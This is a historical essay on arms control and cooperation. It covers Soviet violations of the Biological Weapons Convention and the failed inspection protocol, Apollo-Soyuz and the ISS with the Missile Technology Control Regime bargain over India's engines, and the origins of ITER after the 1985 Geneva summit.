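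The United States could accept these terms because it had already given up biological weapons. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme on 25 November 1969, after officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use. That conclusion and the American nuclear deterrent gave the United States less reason to worry about cheating. The Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, then changed its position in 1971. It had refused foreign inspectors for years, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

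### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was achieving so little that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with the revival. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. General Yefim Smirnov ran the biological weapons programme and wanted to preserve it. Around 1970, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing for weapons based on the new genetics. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the committee would never pay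 for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme agreed that Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership.

Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. A secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian biotechnology organisation but took orders from a new directorate of the General Staff. The Ministries of Defence, Health and Agriculture ran other parts of the programme. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

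Biopreparat probably employed about 30,000 people at its peak, though such estimates rely heavily on former employees' memories. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Much of Biopreparat's cover story was true. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that made medicines, dietary supplements and protein from microbes, and it did need to modernise. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave institutes a legitimate reason to buy the equipment and hire the people that weapons work also required. At least seven or eight factories were standby plants, meant to start mass-producing weapons when the leadership expected a major war. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, distinguishability was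 low and integration was high.

Few Soviet officials knew about the programme either. Zilinskas says it was more highly classified than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners about strategy. The two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological".

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology institute. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that the institute had leaked spores into the air, and in March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation. Livestock in the area did catch anthrax naturally, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the Western scientists who found the Soviet account plausible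 in the 1980s.

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the institute, and that animals had died further along the same line. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the authorities showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

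This evidence settled where the anthrax came from, but a leak alone did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. The institute could claim to have been working on defences, which the convention allows. To prove a violation, outsiders would have needed to know how much anthrax the institute was growing and why, but they had no right to inspect it.

### A defection and a failed agreement

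In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. In March 1990 the British and American governments asked Moscow to shut it down, and between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times.

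Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. They show that from 1986 the leadership discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. Gorbachev had accepted inspectors at a missile plant under the INF Treaty, but opening Biopreparat would have meant admitting that his country had been breaking the biological weapons ban since 1975. His generals were also lying to him about the programme, and by 1991 he was losing power.

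Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. After more defections, Britain and the United States concluded that the work was continuing. That September the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, both military and civilian. The visits were to be reciprocal, and Russian teams went to civilian sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

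The talks on military sites dragged on from 1993 to 1996 and then stopped. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for wearing the talks down and Yeltsin for losing interest. Western governments had more success with Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture's sites, where they paid for conversion to civilian work and gained enough access to confirm it. Those institutes let foreigners in because they needed the money. The Ministry of Defence's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, and nobody outside Russia can be sure that the offensive work ended. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has retracted Yeltsin's admission and maintained that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

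### Did the treaty encourage the programme?

One argument against the convention is that it encouraged the Soviet programme by disarming the other side. A weapon is worth more to a state whose rivals have given it up, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued the chance to surprise enemies who had no defence. He also lists among the reasons for expanding the programme that it could very probably be kept secret, and the convention, which had no inspectors, did nothing to make that harder.

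The sequence of events counts against this argument. The United States gave up its biological weapons because of Nixon's decision, which he announced more than two years before anyone signed the treaty. The Soviet leadership also approved the expansion before signing, but it was negotiating the treaty at the time, so it may already have been counting on weak terms.

Soviet officials' beliefs about the United States are harder to establish. Security officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were still secretly developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. If the leadership thought the Americans were cheating, it was trying to keep up with them rather than exploit their disarmament.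 Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended but may not have told the people below them.

The FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion. They had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages ended by mid-year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggested the deception might have led Moscow to make far more of one weapon. In his 2014 testimony Leitenberg concluded, after interviewing former Soviet officials, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the deception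 might have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow had chosen for other reasons.

The evidence better supports the opposing claim, that the programme would have grown anyway. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and the General Staff tended to copy any new American technology. The generals also worried about a war with China, whose army could draw on a much larger population. None of these motives depended on the treaty. If the United States had kept its own programme, Smirnov could have argued for expansion even more easily. But the Soviet programme had nearly closed in the 1960s, so its growth was not inevitable, and a treaty with real inspection might have given its opponents in the Soviet military a stronger case.

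The treaty probably did more to hide the programme than to enlarge it. The Soviet Union had kept its biological weapons secret before 1972, but after signing it could no longer admit to having any, even to deter an attack. That made a civilian cover much more valuable. The treaty may have had more effect on other countries than on the Soviet Union. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, gives it much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people had feared (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026).

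### Why the inspection protocol failed

The discoveries in Russia, and in Iraq after the Gulf War, persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted occasional visits. Any member that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation.

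The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. The other members did not want to continue without the United States, and at the end of the year American officials proposed shutting down the negotiating group.

Drug companies had reason to worry about inspections, because a firm's most valuable secret may be a particular strain of microbe or the way it grows it, and an inspector could carry either away in a small sample. American companies had already experienced Russian inspectors in a factory during the visits under the Trilateral Statement. The industry's main trade association lobbied against routine visits. Supporters of the protocol replied that it would let companies cover equipment and restrict access, and that chemical firms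 already accepted inspections under the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons.

But each restriction that protected a company also made the inspection less likely to find anything. The American complaints that the protocol was too weak and too intrusive can both be true when a weapons plant and a vaccine plant look alike. Here the trade-off between transparency and security applied to private firms as well as armies, as it might if inspectors had to examine the computers and software of AI companies.

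The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, to see how easily someone else could do the same. Officials said the project was defensive and therefore legal. They may well have been right, but a foreign inspector who found the factory would have had trouble telling it from the start of a weapons programme.

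The protocol might not have exposed a programme like Biopreparat, since a government willing to lie about its factories could also have left them off its list. It would at least have given other members a formal way to request a visit to a suspicious site. A refusal would have been some evidence of a violation, though the United States later drew the wrong conclusion from Iraq's refusals.

### The talks in 2026

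Verification was off the agenda for two decades after 2001. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider verification and six other subjects, including scientific cooperation and confidence-building measures. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It could not adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and had to add a session in February 2026.

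By the end of the August 2026 session, members had accepted 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in private consultations. The accepted text includes almost all of the list of topics for future talks on verification. These agreements are provisional and lapse if members reject the report as a whole. The report would set up another group to discuss verification, but it would not create any inspectors. The United States has questioned wording about whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, and Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions.

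Members also disagree about trade, as they did in the 1990s. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone build a weapon (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Agreement on inspection may therefore depend on a deal on exports.

Without inspectors, a falsely accused state has no trusted way to clear itself. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine both denied. The treaty's members held a formal consultative meeting that September, which ended without agreement, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. Russia still repeats the accusation.

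The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

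## Joint spaceflight from Apollo-Soyuz to the International Space Station

American and Soviet crews first met in orbit in July 1975, three years after their governments agreed to limit missiles and missile defences. Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since 2000. Both joint programmes started at about the same time as an arms control agreement, but only the station depended on one. Russia joined the station programme in 1993 after promising to follow a set of rules on missile exports.

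### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing

President Kennedy first suggested going to the Moon together when he met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy made the offer publicly on 20 September 1963, less than seven weeks after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. He asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a national competition, and why both countries should pay for the same research.

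According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, the historian John Logsdon thinks Kennedy saw the test ban as a first step towards better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Moon offer as the next. But the offer was more improvised than this suggests. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who had forgotten about Vienna, put it into a draft of the speech on speculation. NASA's head, James Webb, heard of it two days before the speech, and nobody prepared Congress.

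The Soviet government gave no official reply, and historians still know little about why. When Ezell and Ezell (1978) were writing *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of Apollo-Soyuz, Soviet officials told them that they did not wish to discuss history. Much of what outsiders know comes from Khrushchev's son Sergei. He said in an interview reported by TerraDaily that Soviet generals feared a joint flight would help the American military learn about their country, and that his father agreed with them but had second thoughts a few weeks later. The generals had reason to worry, because Soviet spacecraft and missiles still shared boosters. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, noted soon after the speech that Soviet engineers could learn a lot about Apollo from American trade journals, while the Americans knew very little about the Soviet programme. A joint flight would therefore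 have exposed the Soviet side more, so the transparency-security trade-off arose again even though the project needed no inspectors.

The offer of a joint Moon landing also met opposition in Washington. A House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. In December 1963 Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent, and according to *The Partnership*, Congress repeated the ban in later spending laws. NASA's engineers were also unenthusiastic. Robert Gilruth, who ran the centre in Houston, said he trembled at the thought of fitting the two countries' equipment together.

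Kennedy was dead by then, but President Johnson kept the offer open, and Webb sent him a list of possible joint projects in January 1964. According to NASA's *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, none went ahead because the Soviet Union decided that August to land its own cosmonauts on the Moon. The test ban had helped make the offer thinkable in Washington, but it did not reduce Soviet secrecy, and Congress probably would not have paid for a joint flight even if Khrushchev had said yes.

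### The Outer Space Treaty

In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect that October. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there.

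The treaty left several military uses of space legal. It allows ballistic missiles to pass through space on their way to a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out. The peaceful-purposes rule covers the Moon but not Earth orbit, so spy satellites and conventional weapons remained legal there, though the ABM Treaty later banned space-based missile defences. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth. American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

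The State Department's account, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, mentions that the superpowers flew joint missions after the treaty took effect. These missions began eight years later, and in the meantime both countries spent heavily on racing each other to the Moon. The treaty did not limit either country's civilian space programme. Its most direct link to joint flight is probably a clause that requires states to help astronauts in distress, since the first talks about a shared docking system were partly about rescue.

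In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Putting it in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Russia denied developing such a weapon and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russian and American crews were living together on the ISS at the time.

### A docking system for both countries

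NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began talking about a common docking system in 1970, after the United States had won the race to the Moon. In April 1972 George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, went to Moscow and settled the main terms of a test flight. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement in Moscow on 24 May. Two days later Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a temporary limit on long-range missiles.

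The docking talks began before either arms agreement existed, and their technical terms were ready weeks before the summit, so the talks can't have depended on the arms agreements. Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, better explains why the leaders approved the docking and the arms agreements in the same week. Between 1972 and 1974 they also signed agreements on medicine, farming, housing and several other subjects. By 1970 the Soviet Union had separated its missiles from its space rockets, which may also have helped, because its engineers could show foreigners a spacecraft without revealing a missile.

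Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a matching cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. The new system was androgynous, meaning that both craft had the same kind of mechanism and either could play the active part. According to a Soviet press kit reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), the active craft extends a guide ring, which catches the ring on the other craft. The guide ring then retracts, pulling the two craft into line, and latches close to make an airtight joint.

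The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, while the crew of Soyuz, the Soviet craft, breathed ordinary air at normal pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked the bends, like a diver who surfaces too fast. The Americans built a docking module that worked as an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz during the joint flight to shorten the time crews had to spend adjusting in the module.

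The design also limited how much each country had to reveal. Each built its own docking system to one agreed set of specifications, according to a document at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Engineers had to know the sizes, forces and signals where the craft met, but much less about the rest of the other country's vehicle. Only about 100 Americans and at most 200 Soviet staff dealt with each other directly.

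Even so, secrecy caused friction. The Americans learned almost by accident that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz ready to launch. Time's *Appointment in Space* reported that the Soviet authorities reluctantly let American astronauts see the Baikonur launch site, which also handled military launches, but flew them in and out at night. The Soviets also kept the site off their maps, though they knew American satellites had photographed it in detail.

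American critics worried that Apollo-Soyuz gave technology away to the Soviet Union. Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's Houston centre at the time, replied that nobody can build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory. The hardware was also nearly obsolete. NASA lent the Soviet side an Apollo radio, for example, but was already replacing that model for the Space Shuttle. Kraft thought the most useful thing the Soviet team could have learned was how NASA managed a large programme, and he doubted that they could apply it. He was defending his own project, but his argument about old hardware is good.

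### The flight and the plans that followed

The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft both took off on 15 July 1975 and docked on 17 July. The three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other over two days and carried out five joint experiments. One critic called the flight "a costly space circus". NASA spent about $214 million on the project and used a leftover spacecraft and rocket worth another $100 million.

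NASA had its own reasons for wanting the Apollo-Soyuz flight. The last crew had left the Skylab space station in February 1974, the Shuttle was years away, and a joint flight kept the Houston team in work. The flight would probably not have happened without détente, but the use of idle spacecraft and engineers made it much less expensive.

*The Partnership* compares Apollo-Soyuz with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the same governments negotiated limits on missiles. Apollo-Soyuz had a launch date and a clear goal, which made it hard for either government to stall, whereas SALT had no deadline. This probably helps explain why the engineers finished on time. But a launch date could not keep a project going once a government had changed its mind, as the next project showed.

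In May 1977 the two governments renewed the space agreement for five years. Their engineers started planning for the Shuttle to dock with Salyut, a Soviet space station, and assumed a first flight in 1981. They were also to study an international space platform. The Shuttle could carry heavy loads and Salyut could stay in orbit for months, so the scientific case was stronger than for Apollo-Soyuz. But relations had soured over human rights and over Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola. By 1978 the White House was asking whether it wanted to be seen as the Soviet Union's partner in another spectacular mission, and it gradually dropped the plan. Relations got much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States let the space agreement lapse in 1982 as part of its sanctions over martial law in Poland.

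The arms talks outlasted cooperation on joint spaceflight and still produced the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Limiting the other side's missiles is useful even when relations are bad, but much of the political value of a joint flight came from showing that relations were good.

Small scientific projects also continued. In 1983, a year after the agreement lapsed, a Soviet satellite carried monkeys and four American medical instruments. This work had little symbolic value, so cancelling it would have been a weak protest.

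### The missile export rules and the Indian engines

By 1993 the Soviet Union was gone and the United States was trying to rescue its space station programme, which was over budget and had not yet launched any hardware. Russia had long experience of running stations and badly needed money. It had also agreed to sell rocket technology to India, which the United States considered a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

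The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a set of export rules, not a treaty, that seven Western governments adopted in 1987. Each member applies the rules through its own export licences, and no inspectors check the results. The strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can travel at least 300 kilometres carrying 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members should normally refuse to sell these or their main parts, and should never sell the factories to make them. The regime limits the spread of weapons to other countries but does not restrict its members' own missiles.

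According to its guidelines, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is not meant to impede national space programmes unless they could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. But much the same technology launches satellites and warheads, so in practice the rules could stop even technology transfers meant for satellite launchers, as The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) observes.

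In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space trading agency, for two cryogenic engines and the technology to make more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* valued the contract at about $350 million. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so it is well suited to lifting heavy satellites into high orbits. But the hydrogen must stay at about −253°C, so crews have to fuel the rocket shortly before launch. This makes the engine poorly suited to missiles, and India and Russia both pointed out that no country had fielded a missile with one.

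American officials were more worried about the manufacturing skills and equipment than the engines, because they thought the skills and equipment would help India build other rockets, including missiles. On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) describes the sanctions as a two-year ban on imports and licensed exports. The dispute continued for another year.

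In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze the sale and bring it within the MTCR's rules. It could still ship some engines, but not the means to make them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Washington had offered the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including the chance to launch American commercial satellites on Russian rockets. Vice-President Al Gore could now hold a meeting on space cooperation with the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, which he had postponed because of the dispute. In September the two men agreed to merge their countries' space station plans, and Russia committed to following the missile export rules.

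NASA then agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years for work on the future station and Shuttle visits to Mir, the Russian station already in orbit. Since the sum was close to the value of the Indian contract, many observers saw it as compensation. Yuri Koptev, head of Russia's space agency, had already made the comparison publicly. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face*, he told a hearing in Moscow that American goodwill would bring in about $600 million. Members of the Russian parliament accused the government of selling out the country's interests for American support, and said only parliament could approve joining the MTCR.

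The export promise was clearly a condition of Russia's entry, since Gore waited for it before opening the talks. The United States had other reasons for wanting Russia in the programme. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station, and officials hoped that Russian hardware would save time and money. They also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Russia would probably have joined even if India had never ordered the engines, but it is much less clear that the Clinton administration could have got the partnership through Congress if Russia had insisted on the full sale.

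Sanctions alone had not stopped the sale in 14 months, and Russia backed down only when contracts were also on offer. This suggests that the contracts mattered at least as much as the sanctions.

### What the deal did to India's rockets

Under the revised contract, Russia supplied seven engines for flight and two mock-ups for ground tests, according to FlightGlobal. An Indian minister told parliament that the sale was "without transfer of technology". But some Indian scientists said they already had the drawings, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. If so, some of the know-how had reached India before the ban.

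India started building its own engine, but this took a long time. The first flight with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in 2010, and the first success came in January 2014. Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the technology, which India would have faced to some extent even with Russian help. In 2012, India tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, which did not depend on cryogenic engines. The restrictions therefore seem to have slowed India's satellite launchers more than its missiles. India joined the MTCR in 2016.

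### Iran, China and the limits of conditions

The United States soon accused Russian organisations of helping Iran to build missiles, despite the 1993 promise. In March 2000 President Clinton signed a law that barred new NASA payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to prevent such exports. At first this had little effect on NASA, because Russia already owed it seats on Soyuz. But that obligation was due to end in 2006, and for more than two years after the Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Soyuz was the only way to get a crew to the station.

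Congress made an exception in 2005 so that NASA could buy seats on Russian spacecraft, and later extended it. From the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, the United States could not launch its own astronauts and paid Russia to carry them. Washington could set conditions in 1993 because Russia wanted to join the station programme, but once American crews depended on Russian spacecraft, it had to relax a condition that Russia had not met.

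China never got a similar offer. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allowed it. Congressman Frank Wolf, who wrote the clause, was concerned about spying and human rights. Congress has repeated the bar in later spending laws, but now lets NASA go ahead with a project after certifying that the project would not pass on sensitive technology. China had applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it, so it had no export promise to offer in exchange for a place on the station.

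It is hard to show that the bar slowed China down. The Chinese government had approved plans for its own station in 1992, long before the bar, and launched the first part in 2021. China might have built the station even if the United States had invited it to join the ISS. But the bar removed the kind of bargaining power Washington had used on Russia.

### The station since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of its space agency, Roscosmos, threatened to end cooperation on the ISS. That July, NASA and Roscosmos instead agreed to swap seats, with each carrying some of the other's crew at no charge. Each country needs at least one person on board to run its part of the station. Neither part works properly alone, because the Russian part provides much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit and the American part supplies most of the electricity.

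In July 2026 the new head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, agreed to keep the station running until 2030, two years longer than Russia's earlier commitment. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had gone to Baikonur for the talks, and NASA confirmed Bakanov's account to SpacePolicyOnline (*Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*). Bakanov said the seat swaps would also last until 2030, but NASA has been more cautious. Its station manager spoke of extending them by a year to 18 months, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. In November a NASA spokesman told Russian reporters that the swaps would continue without payment, as insurance against a faulty spacecraft or a medical emergency, but the magazine Profil (2026) attributed the 2030 end date to Bakanov.

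A Russian tunnel on the station has leaked air for years, and NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about how serious the leaks are. In June 2026 five of the seven crew members took shelter in an American capsule while the other two prepared for major repairs, but Roscosmos then decided to add more sealant instead. The agencies nevertheless plan to wind the station down together in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), although Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, has since said that it might come down a year or two later.

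### Whether flying together built trust

The Apollo-Soyuz teams came to trust each other. Thomas Stafford, the American commander, said that good faith was the key to something so difficult. But the two teams had no more than about 300 people between them, and their governments' policies barely changed. Ten years after the flight, the Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that space cooperation had affected foreign policy in any far-reaching way. This is what one would expect from Kydd's account of costly signals, since neither country made any military concession by docking two spacecraft.

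French scientists kept working with the Soviet space programme through the crises of the early 1980s, because their government thought that the science and an open channel of communication mattered more than a protest. Bad relations did not automatically end joint projects, so the American government had chosen to end its own. But there is no sign that the French projects changed Soviet policy either.

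The ISS has lasted much longer than Apollo-Soyuz, and through worse relations. It has outlasted the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Mutual dependence explains its survival better than trust or the arms control that helped to start the station, because either country would lose its only station by leaving. Russia plans to launch the first part of its own station in 2028, which will make leaving easier.

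When the Shuttle began docking with Mir in 1995, it used a Russian mechanism developed from the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz design, and it later docked with the ISS in much the same way. At Baikonur in July 2026, Isaacman and Bakanov discussed technical standards that the United States and Russia could use on their separate future stations.

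## Joint fusion research from the Geneva summit to ITER

Russia and the West are also still building ITER together, an experimental reactor in southern France meant to test whether nuclear fusion could become a source of energy. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The project goes back to November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, failed to settle their argument over missile defence, and endorsed joint work on fusion. Unlike Russia's place on the space station, ITER did not depend on any arms control agreement.

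### Why fusion suited rivals

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. ITER will heat two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to about 150 million °C, at which point they form a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. In magnetic-confinement fusion, strong magnets hold the plasma away from the reactor walls. The best-understood machine for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists first built in Moscow in 1954. ITER's designers want it to produce ten times as much power from fusion as goes into heating the plasma.

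Fusion research began in secret. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet work, described it openly at Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, and by 1958 the main nuclear powers had declassified their fusion research. In a seminar talk at ITER, Chuyanov explained that fusion had turned out to be much harder than the Soviets expected and was no longer of military interest because they could get plutonium in other ways. A tokamak is also little help in designing a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion. Fusion reactors and weapons still have some overlap, since neutrons from a reactor could make plutonium and some bombs contain tritium, a fusion fuel.

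By the late 1970s the leading countries also wanted much the same expensive machine. Soviet tokamaks had performed so well in the late 1960s that other countries adopted the design, and the United States, Japan and Europe were each building a large one. None of them could easily afford the next step alone. In 1978 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, proposed building a reactor together through the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021) says the Soviet Union was concerned about the cost and could not make all the parts itself.

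The agency ran workshops on the idea for ten years, but the governments did not commit to building anything. McCray (2014), in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics*, blames the end of détente after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By 1985, according to *Creating a Star* (2023), a history by the American ITER office, physicists and engineers feared the workshops would produce little more than a "paper study".

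### One sentence at Geneva

Velikhov was by then advising Gorbachev on science. At his suggestion, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed to George Shultz in the autumn of 1985 that they add fusion to the summit's agenda. The leaders met from 19 to 21 November. They promised to speed up the arms talks but reached no agreement on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, according to the BBC's *Superpowers aim for 'safer world'*. The last of the 13 points in their joint statement, which ITER reproduces, called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars* described this as a single, vaguely worded reference that had still caught American scientists' attention.

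McCray thinks fusion made sense as a subject for the superpowers because their scientists already exchanged information and practical uses were many years away. It also let two governments with huge nuclear arsenals talk about a peaceful use of nuclear energy.

Some American officials still worried about giving technology away. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, had to persuade the most reluctant officials that they would not be "giving the Russians the secret of Star Wars", according to ITER's profile of him. The fear had some technical basis, because tokamaks can heat their plasma with particle beams and SDI was studying particle beams as weapons. On the last day of the summit, the White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985) said in response that scientists in many countries understood the basic physics and that the Soviet Union had built advanced machines itself.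 The White House also promised to follow the guidelines of COCOM, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to communist countries.

The Soviet Union had invented the tokamak, so the Americans had few secrets about how one works. But Soviet industry could not make everything a very large tokamak needed, and a joint fusion project might have taught it how. Some American politicians objected to sharing manufacturing technology for this reason, and also because they feared helping European and Japanese competitors.

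### Fusion and the arms talks

ITER did not result from arms control. Velikhov's idea was already seven years old when the two leaders took it up. Despite the later failure at Reykjavik, delegations from the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began formal talks in March 1987, nine months before the INF Treaty was signed.

At the summit, joint fusion research was partly a substitute for arms control, because it gave the leaders something to announce when they could not agree on missile defence. Reagan told Congress that it was part of "a long-term effort to build a more stable relationship". But the arms talks continued, and the fusion research did nothing to reduce the threat from either side's missiles.

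ITER was mostly a by-product of the thaw in US-Soviet relations that also made the INF Treaty possible. Much the same plan had stalled when relations collapsed in 1979, and it revived when they improved. The thaw explains the project's timing better than its survival. ITER outlived the Soviet Union because its members still wanted a machine that none of them would pay for alone. Without the summit, Europe and Japan would probably have continued with the large tokamaks they were each planning. Many European scientists at first distrusted ITER as a superpower gesture that might never lead to anything.

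### Design by compromise

The first design phase ran from 1988 to 1990 at Garching, near Munich, where each of the four parties sent ten people. A second, much larger phase began in 1992 and needed a permanent central team. Japan, Germany and the United States each offered a site, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that one site would be best, and its list of the disadvantages of splitting the team was twice as long as the list of advantages, but the negotiators split the team among all three sites. They made Moscow the formal seat of the project's council because the Soviet Union had not offered a site.

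The parties also wanted different machines. Japan, which needed new sources of energy, wanted one that would lead quickly to power stations, while many American researchers preferred smaller experiments on existing equipment. The design grew to satisfy everybody. Its first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, stepped down in 1994 after conflicts with the council, and later said the search for compromise had often overridden the project's needs.

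Russia took the Soviet Union's place but was too poor in the 1990s to do its full share of the work. The other partners worked around this, which Åberg thinks was possible partly because the scientists had known each other for years and trusted each other's abilities.

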